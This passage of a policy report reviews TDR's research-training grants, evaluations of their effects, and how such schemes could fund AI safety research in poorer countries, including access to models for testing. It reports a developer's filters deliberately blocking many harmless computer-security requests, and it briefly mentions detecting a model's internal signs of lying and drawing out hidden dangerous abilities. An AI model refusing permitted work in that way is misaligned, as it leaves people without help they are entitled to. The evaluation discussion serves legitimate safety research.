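| SORT IT course | Staff of public health programmes | About a year | Health data that nobody uses |

### Degrees abroad and closer to home

Between 1975 and 1996 TDR awarded 1,438 postgraduate training grants, a third of them to candidates from the least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest states. In the first ten years a PhD in the United Kingdom or the United States cost about $100,000 on average. TDR's entire income for 1977 would have paid for about 115 such PhDs.

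Training students abroad caused "a lot of brain drain", according to Pascal Launois, who heads TDR's capacity-strengthening unit. He is quoted in *Flagship Training Programme Boosts Research in Neglected Tropical Diseases in Global South*, a Health Policy Watch article produced with TDR. Many of the students who did return found that their institutions had made no commitment to their work. Yet the paper Launois co-wrote with Ogundahunsi and colleagues reports that more than 85% of past grantees went home and stayed active in their field. The accounts may differ because he had the earliest students in mind, or because people who stayed abroad were harder to trace.

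In the mid-1980s TDR switched to the "sandwich" PhD, in which students took courses at a foreign university, went home to do their research, and returned to the university to write and defend their theses. This cut their time abroad and meant their theses were about problems at home. It partly addressed Professor Thairu's complaint that foreign training drew scientists away from local problems.

Most trainees still travelled. In *Impact of Health Research Capacity Strengthening in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, Minja, Nsanzabana and colleagues (2011) surveyed people who had completed TDR grants between 2000 and 2008. Of the research trainees who answered, 82% had moved abroad, for 21 months on average. The most popular choice for a master's degree was the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, rather than a European university. Women received only 28% of the training grants,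 and one of them told the researchers that a man who is offered a grant "will just get up and go", while a woman has to think of her responsibilities at home. Some 57% of grantees came from English-speaking countries and 20% from French-speaking ones, and a French-speaking scientist said that poor English had kept him and his colleagues from applying.

In 2015 TDR moved its master's training to universities in low- and middle-income countries. In its *Call for applications from training institutions*, TDR asked each university to take 5–10 fellows a year and offered it 10% of the grant for administration. Universities needed at least five years' experience teaching the relevant courses. The fellowship covered flights, tuition, insurance, books, a laptop and thesis research. Foreign students also got a living allowance, and TDR provided money for an intensive language course. Students must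 now apply within their own region, according to TDR's *Postgraduate training scheme*, so a Ugandan may study in Johannesburg but not in Dhaka.

The new scheme had trained 546 students by January 2026 (TDR's *Training tomorrow's public health leaders* (2026)), or about 50 a year. TDR awarded more grants up to 1996, about 65 a year, but only half as many as the new scheme in 1997–2010, when it awarded 356 in 14 years. The counts are not strictly comparable, because the older grants included many PhDs and the new scheme mainly pays for master's degrees. TDR made hardly any training grants for three years after a restructuring in 2011, before the new scheme began.

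### Money for people who come back

A university that is short of lecturers will usually want a new PhD to teach. Lecturers who teach full time publish little, and without publications they have trouble winning grants that would reduce their teaching. TDR's re-entry grant gave returning scientists two years of research money before this could happen. A 2014 call on the website fundsforNGOs restricted the grant to people with a PhD who already had a job at the institution they were returning to.

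TDR awarded 116 research training grants and 83 re-entry grants between 2000 and 2008. According to Minja and colleagues, Africa received about two-thirds of the training grants but less than two-fifths of the re-entry grants, while the Americas received under a tenth of the training grants and nearly two-fifths of the re-entry grants. (The published shares for training grants add up to about 110%, so these are approximate.) TDR judged re-entry proposals on scientific merit, which probably favoured people returning to well-equipped institutions in countries like Brazil. A scientist returning to a poorly equipped laboratory in Congo needed the money more but would have found it harder to write a convincing proposal.

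The company fellowship was for people further along in their careers. In the late 1990s Opokua Ofori-Anyinam, a Ghanaian scientist, was working on a malaria vaccine at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) in Belgium. She and her supervisor, Nadia Tornieporth, noticed that Africans rarely led research in Africa. TDR's *Strengthening research capacity benefits scientists, product developers and disease-endemic countries* (2019) describes how Tornieporth proposed to TDR that researchers from poorer countries spend a year at the company learning to run clinical trials. The first fellow started in 1999.

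The scheme had only nine fellows up to 2007, all at GSK, according to *Benefits and barriers in a clinical research competency development scheme*. The Gates Foundation then became the main funder, more companies and product development partnerships took part, and the total reached 128 fellows by 2021. EDCTP, a European funder of clinical trials, joined in 2014. According to its *Guide for Applicants* (2014), EDCTP paid only for people employed in sub-Saharan Africa and placed them with companies in Europe, while TDR could pay for people from any low- or middle-income country.

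Applicants for the current version of the fellowship must have worked in clinical research in their home country for the previous two years and must return there for at least two more, according to MESA's *TDR Call for Applications*. The rule doesn't give them resources for research once they return. In *From fellows to leaders*, Vahedi, Assefa and colleagues (2026) asked 88 former fellows what had been difficult on their return. The most common answer was lack of research money (35 mentions), followed by weak support from their institutions (18) and heavy teaching or service duties (11%). The re-entry grant was supposed to solve these problems for younger scientists, and TDR now adds a reintegration period of up to 12 months to the fellowship itself.

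### Building places to work

TDR's first institutional grants were long-term and awarded without competition. TDR chose institutions and helped them acquire or improve what they needed for research. After about ten years, it had supported 89 institutions. From 1987 it required a scientific project of real merit, related where possible to local disease control. Later grants were fully competitive. By 2010, more than 490 institutions in 45 countries had received TDR grants.

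The institution-strengthening grants of the 2000s could pay for laboratory equipment, training, computers and internet connections. Their value depended on what other research funding a country had. When Minja and colleagues visited four of the institutions, scientists in Congo and Yemen said the grants were essential to keep basic work going, because their governments put little money into research. In India and Brazil the grants were a useful extra, mainly for junior researchers who could not yet compete for large international awards.

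From 1988, TDR and the Rockefeller Foundation funded partnership grants that linked an institution in a poorer country to a more experienced one, often in Europe, North America or Australia. One of the first grants went to a university department in Bamako, Mali, where Yeya Touré was studying the mosquitoes that carry malaria. The grant ran from 1988 to 1993, and the Malaria Research and Training Centre grew out of it, with Touré as its first director. He worked with the US National Institutes of Health and the University of Rome.

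The centre began by studying the biology and genetics of mosquitoes. After Ogobara Doumbo arrived, it expanded into parasites, clinical research and vaccines. TDR gave it a second, four-year grant for work on malaria and schistosomiasis. American agencies then paid for over 20 laboratories, a guest house, field vehicles and a satellite internet link, and money also came from France, Italy and the European Commission. By the time Touré left in 2001 to manage malaria research at TDR, the centre had grown from four researchers to more than 30. Doumbo and a colleague, Sékou Traoré, took over.

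TDR's first company fellow, Mahamadou Thera from Mali, went on to lead several vaccine and drug trials at the Bamako centre. A university in Bamako now hosts TDR master's students from Togo, Burkina Faso and the Democratic Republic of Congo, who can study there in French.

This is TDR's favourite example, so it is not typical of the 490 institutions. Funders with far more money provided most of the buildings and equipment, and Touré was already doing research that interested them. Still, TDR funded the centre early, when there were only four people to support, and then funded it again. The centre also survived its founder's departure, which many small research groups do not.

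Something similar happened on a smaller scale in Ethiopia. Kaba, Solomon and colleagues (2023), in *Contribution of the World Health Organization/ the special program for research*, interviewed a scientist at Jimma University who had used a TDR PhD grant to set up a laboratory. It became a centre for tropical and infectious diseases where more than 50 doctoral students and other researchers now work. Ethiopian grantees in the same study complained that TDR's grants were small, that support tended to stop when one person's project ended, and that TDR kept poor track of what followed, without which a funder will not know which of its small grants are growing into institutions like the one in Bamako.

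### Short courses for people with jobs

Scientists who are experts in their field may still lack management skills such as budgeting. In 2007 TDR began working with CIDEIM, a research centre in Cali, Colombia, on a course in planning and evaluating projects. CIDEIM translated the course into Spanish and trained people from other institutions to teach it. TDR now has seven regional training centres of this kind, according to *Strengthening equitable research capacity in response to infectious diseases of poverty* (Asampong, Echavarria Mejia and colleagues, 2026), one of whose authors works at CIDEIM. By March 2025 the Cali centre had given more than 110 courses to over 1,500 people and had certified over 100 trainers.

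Training trainers helps the courses spread, but only to a limited extent. In Honduras more than 60 people took the courses, about 15 became trainers, and at least four have repeated or adapted the training for others. Trainers have other jobs, and their universities do not always count this work towards promotion. Online courses reach more people, but a smaller share of them stay. Over 14,000 people registered for TDR's online courses in 2025, and between 30% and 60% of learners completed one or more modules.

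The Structured Operational Research and Training Initiative (SORT IT) is stricter. It grew out of courses run by Médecins Sans Frontières and the tuberculosis organisation The Union, which TDR joined in 2012. Amara Leno, the livestock official in Sierra Leone, took one of these courses. Participants are doctors, nurses, data analysts and programme officers, often with no research experience, and each brings a question from work. TDR's *SORT IT operational research and training* sets out four modules with deadlines between them:

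1. Participants learn to design a study, and submit their plan and ethics form within three weeks.
2. They learn to enter and analyse data, and hand in their data documents within two weeks. They must finish collecting data about six weeks before the next module.
3. They write a paper and send it to a journal within four weeks.
4. They learn to present the findings to officials, and produce a short brief and a talk within two weeks.

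SORT IT has enrolled 1,015 people from 94 countries since 2009. Anyone who misses a milestone cannot go on to the next stage. Applicants need a letter from their programme's manager or another authority confirming that their question matters and giving them time to work on it. The letter is useful because the official who might act on the answer has agreed in advance that it is worth having. Applicants also promise to return to their programme and use what they have learned there for at least 18 months.

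TDR uses the same method for some research grants. TDR and the WHO Regional Office for Africa offered up to $15,000 per project for 2026–27 and accepted applications in English, French or Portuguese. InfoNTD lists a letter from a public health manager among the requirements.

### What did not work

Open competition favoured institutions that were already strong. Ogundahunsi and colleagues write that established institutions in middle-income countries, many of which had received earlier TDR grants, had an advantage over those in low-income countries. A university with a grants office and a publication record writes a better proposal, and if it wins, its next proposal will be stronger still. Asampong and colleagues describe the same effect in partnerships, where institutions with many partners tend to attract more.

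To correct the bias towards strong institutions, TDR ran some competitions only for low-income countries. This is a sensible compromise, since applicants still have to show that they can do the work but don't have to outcompete institutions in São Paulo. However, a weaker institution may achieve less with the same money, at least at first. A programme meant only to maximise results per dollar would therefore accept the bias, but one of TDR's two objectives was to build capacity where there was little.

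The leadership grants failed for a different reason. In 1991 TDR's scientific advisers found that the lead scientist's academic qualifications did not reliably predict whether an institution-building project would succeed. Projects did well when they had capable, committed leaders and long-standing links with other institutions. In 2007 TDR therefore offered grants to train researchers in management, priority-setting and similar skills, including a visit to Geneva during the World Health Assembly. Ten people received grants after their home institutions nominated them.

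Once an institution had nominated someone, however, TDR could not maintain a strong link with the institution's leaders during the three-year grant. TDR saw no clear benefit to the institutions, could not measure one, and ended the scheme in 2010. The advisers' diagnosis may well have been correct, but a course for one researcher gives them no authority over budgets or promotions, and the people who had that authority were hardly involved.

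The 2006 reviewers criticised training inside product work. It probably failed because a team with a drug trial to finish has good reason to hire people who can already do the job. An AI programme would face the same pressure whenever a test had to be ready before a model's release, so it should give training a budget that project managers cannot spend on anything else.

### Which grants would suit AI safety

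The re-entry grant needs the least change. A computer scientist who returns to Accra with a PhD could use two years of funding to reduce her teaching, hire an assistant and pay for access to models. The sandwich PhD would also work well. A student could learn testing methods in Toronto, spend two years studying medical chatbots with a hospital in Kumasi, and return to Toronto to write the thesis. Finding a supervisor in Ghana would be the hard part, so the student might need two, one in computer science and one in medicine.

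The promise to return would need rewriting for AI researchers. A malaria researcher who takes a job at a foreign company usually has to move, but an AI researcher may be able to work remotely from Nairobi for a company in California. She would keep her promise to live in Kenya without contributing to Kenyan safety research. SORT IT's version is better because it ties people to a programme or institution rather than to a country.

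An AI safety programme could adopt, with few changes, the partnership grants and the project-planning course from Cali, which has little to do with disease. It could not start the master's scheme in its present form, because few universities in lower-resource countries are likely to have taught AI safety for five years. It would have to add the subject to existing degrees in computer science, law or public health.

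Institution-strengthening grants are designed for groups with a laboratory. One grantee told Minja and colleagues that TDR had paid for his laboratory's first machine for copying DNA, and such a machine can stay useful after the grant ends. An AI group that rents computing power and pays for each query to a model keeps only its people and data when the money stops. Its grants would have to last longer than three years, or another funder would have to be ready to take over, as American agencies did in Bamako.

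The company fellowship depended on a shared interest. GSK needed skilled investigators in Africa to test its malaria vaccine, and at least half of its TDR fellows during the vaccine's development went on to lead or join such research at home. Frontier AI developers have no similar need for testers in places like Lusaka, and a fellow who hoped for a job at the company might hesitate to publish unfavourable findings about its models. Government testing institutes, such as Singapore's, or non-profit evaluators would be safer hosts.

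SORT IT's deadlines would work for almost any subject, but its applicants come from health programmes that already collect data. The nearest equivalents in AI are a central bank's fraud team, a hospital that uses a chatbot or a welfare office that automates decisions. Many such bodies keep no record of AI errors, so a participant might have to spend most of the year creating one. A manager could also block a study by refusing to provide the letter that applicants need. A health official has little reason to oppose a study of why patients stop taking their pills, but a welfare official may not want anyone to count the people whose payments the software wrongly stopped. For such studies, an AI course should also accept a letter from an ombudsman, a court or a consumer group.

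## What evaluations of TDR's grants have found

Most former TDR grant holders have done well, and most of them say that TDR helped. It is much harder to tell how much of their success came from the grants. In five evaluations published between 2011 and 2026, nobody followed up the applicants whom TDR turned down, so there is no record of how similar scientists did without the money.

### Who answered the questions

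Minja and colleagues e-mailed questionnaires to people and institutions that had completed a TDR grant between 2000 and 2008. They also interviewed ten training grantees and visited four institutions. *Tracking the career development of scientists in low- and middle-income countries* (Halpaap, Vahedi and colleagues, 2017) used a career survey that the European Science Foundation ran in 2014 for TDR and four European organisations.

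The other three evaluations cover the company fellowship. *Research Capacity Strengthening in Low and Middle Income Countries* (Käser, Maure and colleagues, 2016) summarises an external evaluation that two institutes, in Basel and Barcelona, carried out in 2012 and 2013. Vahedi and colleagues surveyed former fellows in late 2025. A companion study, *Evaluation of scientific outcomes of TDR-supported clinical research and development fellows* (Vahedi, Dahal and colleagues, 2026), counted the scientific papers that fellows published before and after their placements.

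| Study | Grants covered | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Minja and colleagues | Grants completed in 2000–2008 | 59 of 88 training grantees, 25 of 40 re-entry grantees, 8 of 20 institutions |
| Halpaap and colleagues | Degrees completed in 2000–2012 | 77 of 304 trainees |
| Käser and colleagues | Company fellowships, 1999–2012 | 21 of 27 fellows, 9 of 16 hosts, 3 of 25 home institutions |
| Vahedi and colleagues, survey | Company fellowships, 1999–2021 | 88 of 128 fellows |
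| Vahedi and colleagues, publications | Company fellowships, 1999–2021 | No questionnaire; publication records for 76 of 128 fellows |

Some of the papers report higher response rates than those given here. Halpaap and colleagues report a rate of 66% among the 117 people who had already agreed to take part. TDR had tried to contact 304 people, 187 of whom never replied, so the response rate for the whole group was only about a quarter. People who have left research are probably over-represented among those who didn't answer, since a university address often stops working when its owner leaves.

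TDR avoided this problem in Brazil, where researchers must keep a profile in a national database if they want grants or academic posts. Halpaap and colleagues looked up 212 Brazilians whom TDR had trained and found that 86% had updated their profiles in the past two years and were still involved in research. This figure is more reliable than the survey's figures because it includes people who would have ignored a questionnaire. But Brazil has more research jobs than most of the countries TDR works in, so the figure may not hold elsewhere.

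Home institutions were supposed to benefit when a company fellow returned, but only three of the 25 replied to the evaluators, who could find a current contact at only ten. Nearly everything known about what the fellowship did for institutions therefore comes from the fellows. The eight institutions that answered Minja and colleagues had each trained an average of 53 scientists during a three-year grant, 20 of them with TDR's money. They had also trained nine technicians each and kept "at least one", which is a low threshold for judging retention.

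In Ethiopia, Kaba and colleagues interviewed about 20 people with links to TDR. They report that TDR helped the Armauer Hansen Research Institute in Addis Ababa start its postgraduate training, and that the institute now has 74 postgraduate students. They also say that TDR's contribution is difficult to separate from those of other funders.

TDR staff co-wrote all five of the evaluations in the table. They published unflattering results, but former grantees who hope for another grant may still give favourable answers. The European Science Foundation dealt with this by making its survey anonymous and destroying contact details before the analysis. Almost a quarter of respondents said their work had significantly influenced policy or practice, but the anonymity meant that nobody could check this. The evaluators also could not compare types of grant, because 68% of respondents did not know which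 type they had received.

### What grantees did next

Of the 59 training grantees who answered Minja and colleagues, 20% had won a competitive research grant before their TDR training and 34% won one afterwards. Among those with no earlier grant, 42% won one after training. That is about 20 people, which is also 34% of 59, so either none of the earlier winners won again or the 34% leaves them out. Among re-entry grantees, the share of research groups with grants rose from 67% to 85%.

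Of the 88 company fellows in the 2025 survey, 49 had won at least one competitive grant since their placement. The median total was about $512,000, and totals ranged from $700 to $70 million. Thirty-eight fellows were principal investigators, and 70 supervised staff or students.

Evidence about skills is weaker because it relies on self-assessment. Among training grantees, 74% rated their research skills at 6 or 7 on a scale from 1 to 7. More than 90% of the company fellows who answered the external evaluators said their skills had become better or much better. Nobody had tested the fellows before the fellowship, so they had to judge the change from memory. Käser and colleagues warn that, without data from before the training, what the fellows did afterwards is not evidence that the programme advanced their careers.

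Grantees' complaints are more informative than their praise, since they have little to gain by complaining. Training grantees credited TDR with improving their research proposals, but gave it less credit for helping them run a project or communicate the results. One man said the most important skills included managing the grant, which TDR had assumed he could already do. Of the 21 company fellows who answered, 17 said their home institutions were short of funding, and only three thought the fellowship had helped with that. Eight called their return "problematic", and three said the problems were never resolved, even though their employers had agreed to take them back at their old level or higher.

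The evaluators recommended a re-entry grant for fellows, and TDR later funded their return. When Vahedi and colleagues asked about this funding in 2025, 54 of 88 fellows said it had substantially or fully strengthened clinical research at their institutions, while 16 said it had not done so at all. Surveys like these are a good way to find faults in a grant, even without a comparison group.

### What the publication records add

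Vahedi and colleagues used publication records, which do not depend on memory or politeness, and found 1,821 papers by 76 fellows. The median number per fellow rose from 5 before the placement to 14 after it. They attribute part of the rise to the fellowship but accept that their method cannot prove this.

However, the two periods differ in length. The median fellow in the 2025 survey had finished their placement about seven years earlier. Someone who wrote five papers in the five years before a placement and kept up the same pace would have written eight in the eight years after it began. The longer period doesn't account for the other six papers, but scientists often publish more in their forties than in their early thirties even without a fellowship.

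Fellows also did not lead most of their additional papers, which is a weak result for a programme meant to produce research leaders. In medical research, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last author is usually the senior scientist in charge. Fellows had 797 more papers after their placements than before, and they were middle authors on 600 of these. The share of their papers on which they were first author fell from 30.7% to 19.2%, while the share on which they were last author rose only from 8.0% to 11.0%.

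The survey of fellows alone would have given too favourable a picture, as a comparison with the publication records shows. In the survey, 58 of 88 fellows reported a substantial or significant improvement in first authorship. They may have been thinking of the number of first-author papers, which rose from 157 to 251, but the share of their papers that were first-author fell. Of the 88, 63 also said that they collaborated at least sometimes with researchers in other poorer countries, but only 3% of the papers came from such partnerships without a co-author in a rich country. The fellows weren't necessarily wrong, since some collaborations don't lead to papers.

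All these figures exclude the 52 fellows without a verifiable record. Some may simply have lacked a profile that the researchers could match. If none of the 52 had published anything, the median after the placement would be at most 8 rather than 14.

### How good selection can look like a good grant

TDR tried to choose promising people, who tend to succeed anyway. An invented example shows how large this selection bias can be.

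Suppose that 200 people apply for 100 grants. Half are strong researchers, and 60% of them would win a major research grant within five years without any help. The other half are average, and 20% of them would. The selection committee picks 80 strong applicants and 20 average ones.

Even if the programme's grant has no effect, 52 of the 100 people it supports in this example go on to win a major grant (48 strong applicants and 4 average ones), compared with 28 of the 100 it rejected (12 strong and 16 average). The supported group does almost twice as well purely because the committee chose more of the strong applicants.

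A survey can make the difference look even larger. If 75% of the 52 successful people answer the questionnaire but only 50% of the other 48 do, the evaluators will hear from 39 successful people and 24 others, and report a success rate of 62%. Perhaps only 10% of the group had won a major grant when they applied, because they were young. The programme could then report a rise from 10% to 62% even if its grant had no effect.

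TDR's grants surely had some effect, if only by paying for laboratory equipment. But the rise from 20% to 34% in Minja and colleagues could easily be due entirely to selection and ordinary career progress, or almost entirely to the grant. Halpaap and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design their survey to separate these explanations, and the 2025 survey likewise reports that it had no comparison group.

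One remedy is to compare applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it. If a committee scores proposals out of 100 and funds everything from 70 upwards, applicants who score 69 and 70 are practically the same, but only those with 70 get the money. Suppose that 45% of the people just above the line later win a major grant, against 40% of those just below. The programme then raises their chances by about 5 percentage points, far less than the 24-point gap between all winners and all losers in the example. This result applies only to borderline applicants, and a grant might do more or less for the strongest ones.

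This method needs many applicants. With 20 on each side of the line, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 30 percentage points, and with 100 on each side it could still produce one of about 14. A small programme would have to combine applicants from several years. It could also draw lots among all the applicants the committee considers good enough. This would give it a larger comparison group, and applicants might find it fairer than a decision based on a one-point difference in scores.

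TDR could have formed a comparison group from unsuccessful applicants to the company fellowship. According to Käser and colleagues, every selection round attracted at least twice as many eligible applicants as there were places. Following up those who were not selected would have required little more than sending them the same questionnaire as the fellows.

A comparison group matters less when the outcome would rarely happen without the programme. SORT IT, the course for public health staff, requires every participant to submit a paper to a journal. *Building Global Capacity for Conducting Operational Research Using the SORT IT Model* reports on the 20 courses completed between 2009 and 2014. Of 236 participants, 213 met every deadline, and journals had published or accepted 197 of the 228 papers submitted. Few district doctors or data clerks would have published a study within about ten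 months without the course, so it probably deserves most of the credit. These figures don't show whether the papers changed anything. Tripathy, Kumar and colleagues (2018) examined that question for six of the courses in *Does the Structured Operational Research and Training Initiative (SORT IT)*, but their evidence also came partly from e-mailed questions.

### Did 85% of grantees go home?

The best-known figure about TDR's training is that more than 85% of past grantees returned home and stayed active in their field. It comes from Ogundahunsi and colleagues, who wrote from the perspective of TDR's secretariat. The figure directly follows a sentence about grants awarded between 1997 and 2010, so it probably describes that period rather than the early years of brain drain.

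The figure's origin is unclear. Ogundahunsi and colleagues cite the 2011 evaluation by Minja and colleagues, but the text of that paper does not report how many people returned home. The only 85% in it is the share of re-entry grantees' research groups that later won grants. The return figure may have come from TDR's own records, or someone may have confused it with the share of groups that won grants.

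Other figures on return are easier to trace, though they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 85% | Went home and stayed active in their field | Training grantees, probably from 1997–2010 |
| 96% | Went back to their region of origin after the degree | The 77 trainees who answered, out of 304 |
| All but one of 41 | Went back to their home institution, as the fellowship required for at least a year | Company fellows up to 2013 |
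| 70.5% | Were living in their country of citizenship, typically seven years later | 88 company fellows |

The 96% figure is the highest of these but also the weakest. It measures return to a trainee's region rather than country, so a Ugandan who settled in Johannesburg would count as having returned. It also leaves out three-quarters of the trainees. About 74 of the 77 respondents had returned. The true rate would be 24% if the other 227 trainees had all stayed abroad, and 99% if they had all returned. It is presumably much nearer the top of that range, but the survey can't show how near.

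A programme that tracks its fellows for only a year after they return will miss later departures. Käser and colleagues concluded from the fellows' first year back that the fellowship was "surely not contributing" to brain drain. By 2025, 19 of the 88 fellows surveyed were living in high-income countries, mostly for doctorates or research fellowships, even though the survey was meant only for people who had first returned to a poorer country. The survey paper's table of current residence contradicts this figure, but it looks like a copying error, because it matches the table of citizenship almost exactly and puts only two people in Western Europe. Some of the 19 will no doubt go home again.

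TDR also chose people who were likely to return. Applicants for a training grant had to have worked for at least a year for an organisation in a low- or middle-income country. They also needed a contract promising them the same or an equivalent job when they finished. Halpaap and colleagues think these rules help explain the high rate.

Results from another programme suggest that return rates vary greatly between countries. The Fogarty International Center, part of the US National Institutes of Health, funds training for foreign researchers and studied whether trainees went home afterwards. Njoroge reports for the news site SciDev.Net that everyone from Peru and Thailand had gone home, compared with 64% of those from China and 31% of those from India. The centre found that the length of the training seemed to make no difference, while the trainee's country and level of training did.

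Money is only part of the reason researchers emigrate. In *Strategies to discourage brain drain*, Kupfer and colleagues (2004) list a shortage of research funds, poor facilities, limited career prospects, a lack of stimulating colleagues, threats of violence and bad schools for children. They point out that a science funder can address the shortage of research funds but not the violence.

An AI safety programme should probably expect fewer trainees to return and stay in the field than TDR did. Of the trainees who answered Halpaap and colleagues' survey, 83% worked in the public sector, and a specialist in sleeping sickness has few private employers to choose from. AI companies compete for people who can test and train models, and can pay far more than a university in Kampala, so guaranteeing trainees their old lecturing jobs would keep fewer of them.

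Whether researchers return home is also a poor measure of success in AI, where people can work for a foreign company without leaving Nairobi. That measure would also count a researcher in Toronto who supervised four safety students in Accra as a loss. A better one would be what researchers work on and for whom.

### What to measure from the first grant

TDR now has formal targets, but they would not solve the problem of selection. Its performance framework for 2024–2029 (TDR, 2025) sets a target for at least 80% of trainees and fellows to show career progress, higher scientific output or both, three to five years after training. Training grantees in the 2011 evaluation were 33 years old on average, and most able people of that age will have been promoted or have published more within five years, whoever paid for their degree. TDR could therefore meet the target even if its grants had no effect,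 so the target is not much help in deciding which grants to keep.

An AI programme could do better at little cost if it started before making any awards. These would be the main things to record:

| What to record | When | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Job, research funding, published work and time spent on safety research | At application | All applicants |
| Reviewers' scores and the cut-off | At selection | The selection committee |
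| Results of a practical exercise, such as finding planted faults in a chatbot's answers | Before and after training | Graders who don't know which answers came first |
| Share of working time spent on safety research, and who pays for it | Every year for at least five years | Grantees and shortlisted applicants who missed out |
| Changes that a developer, regulator or buyer made because of the research | Every year | The organisation that made the change |
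| Researchers still employed, and posts that other funders pay for | Two years after an institutional grant ends | The institution, as a condition of the grant |

Keeping in touch with unsuccessful applicants is the hardest part, since they have no obligation to the programme. The application form could ask for permission to contact them, and the programme could pay them a small fee for each yearly reply. Public profiles and publication records would fill some gaps, as the national database did in Brazil. SORT IT already follows its participants for up to 18 months to see whether they use their skills and whether their research has changed policy or practice, according to *Quality, Equity and Utility of Observational Studies*.

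Recording every application would also show whether a programme loses people before they apply or during selection. Women received 28% of TDR's training grants in 2000–2008, but Minja and colleagues do not report how many applied. If few women applied, TDR needed to change what it offered, perhaps with shorter stays abroad or help with childcare. If many applied and few won, it needed to examine how its reviewers judged applications. The same applies to French speakers, who may have been put off by an English form or marked down for how they filled it in.

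One of TDR's research indicators, the number of tools and strategies that have been in use for at least two years, would transfer well to an AI programme. The programme could count safety tests in the same way, if someone outside it was using them and had kept them up to date. Counting papers would be a mistake, because other people led many of the company fellows' additional papers.

The programme should hire outside evaluators at the start and agree that they will publish whatever they find. It should write down which results would make it change or close a grant. For instance, if fellows just above the cut-off were doing no more safety research after five years than applicants just below it, the money could go to salaries at home institutions instead. With about 100 people on each side, only a fairly large effect would show up clearly, so the board would have to decide in advance how much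 uncertainty it could accept.

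## Access to AI models, computing power and staff

A malaria researcher in Bamako can collect parasites from patients at a nearby clinic, but an AI safety researcher in Nairobi may depend on a model that a company in California owns, runs and can withdraw. She also needs colleagues who know the field and, for some experiments, her own chips. A joint programme would have to secure models, computing power and staff, and money alone would not get it all the models it needs.

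### Levels of access to a model

In black-box testing, a researcher sends a model questions and reads its answers. With grey-box access, she can also see some of the numbers the model computes to produce an answer, or retrain the model on her own data. White-box access lets her inspect and change everything inside the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains what each level adds.

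Grey-box access helps testers find rare mistakes. A model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and picking one. Suppose a chatbot, asked whether a child can take an adult dose of a drug, answers "yes" one time in 100. A black-box tester who asks 20 times has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of never seeing the mistake. A grey-box tester, who can read the probabilities, would see the 1% after asking once, at least when the answer is a single word. With white-box access, researchers can also look for internal patterns that accompany lying, or alter the model's internal state to bring out dangerous abilities that questions alone would not reveal.

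In practice, researchers get access in four ways.

| Route | Research it allows | Who has it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot or paid interface | Tests of answers in local languages and uses | Anyone who can pay, in a country the company serves |
| Researcher programme | The same tests with free credits | Mainly academics and non-profit researchers who qualify |
| Testing before release | Finding faults while the developer can still fix them, sometimes on versions without safeguards | A few evaluators, mostly ones the developer chooses |
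| Full weights | Studying a model's insides, retraining it, repeating an experiment years later | Anyone with the hardware, for open-weight models; hardly anyone outside the company, for closed ones |

Charnock and colleagues point out that safeguards on the public version of a model can hide what it is able to do, and that limits on the number of questions may leave a tester with too few answers for reliable statistics. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately designed Fable 5's filters to block many harmless requests about computer security, and it sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Users get a notice when this happens, but a researcher who ran thousands of questions automatically and ignored the notices would end up with a mixture of two models' answers.

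### Who gets free access

OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 in credits, valid for a year, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. The credits cover only public models, and applicants must live in a country where the company sells access to its programming interface. Anthropic also gives safety researchers free credits, but not for unreleased models. In July 2026 OpenAI offered 100,000 academics free use of its most advanced models through 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). That offer is mainly for scientists and mathematicians who want help with their own work, and a ChatGPT account would be poorly suited to sending a model 30,000 test questions.

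*After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programmes that give researchers AI models or computing power. American companies run six, and American or Canadian institutions run the other four. Half accept only certain types of institution. Lavinda found only three hidden conditions across all ten programmes, having expected many. But six programmes did not state how long access lasts, and seven did not report whether anyone used what they had given out.

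She also followed an award of her own, in which a provider gave her research group 25 places. Her university required a review even of free AI tools, so she asked whether the group could use the places. After 18 days she had received only an automatic ticket. This is one case. A university in Lusaka with no AI policy might let a researcher start the same day, or it might equally have nobody with the authority to sign a contract. A programme could find out where such delays occur by asking its grantees when they first used their access.

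Researchers in places that a developer does not serve sometimes turn to unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) attributes this market to high prices and to regional restrictions on places including China. The resellers break the developers' terms, and the paper's subtitle refers to "deceptive model claims". Getting a different model from the one advertised may not matter to someone who wants help with coding, but it makes a safety test worthless. A joint programme could buy access from the developers and share it among its grantees, which would solve the problem of price but not of regional restrictions.

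### Testing before release

Access to models for testing before release is the hardest kind to get, apart from access to the weights of closed models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that developers still decide what access outsiders get and rarely let them see a model's internals, source code or training data. The evaluators that Charnock and colleagues name are British or American, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and METR.

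Even evaluators who get access to a model have little time to test it. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues, but the British institute and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one to three weeks, testers can usually find only obvious faults, using tests they already have. Developers have reason to be careful about giving access, because an evaluator could leak trade secrets or misuse a version without safeguards, and supervising outsiders takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks, for instance by letting evaluators work through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the company's servers.

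A group in Nairobi would need more preparation than one in London, because it would have to translate questions and find native speakers to check the answers. It could do most of that work before it gets access to the model. A programme that kept a secret set of Swahili and Hausa questions ready, and reviewers on call, could do useful work even in a week, but it would still need a developer to invite it.

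### The June 2026 export-control order

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos 5, for defending computer systems. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reports roughly 200 partner organisations in more than 15 countries.

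On 12 June the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to either model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this covered everyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, wherever they were. A researcher in Nairobi lost access, and the order also applied to foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

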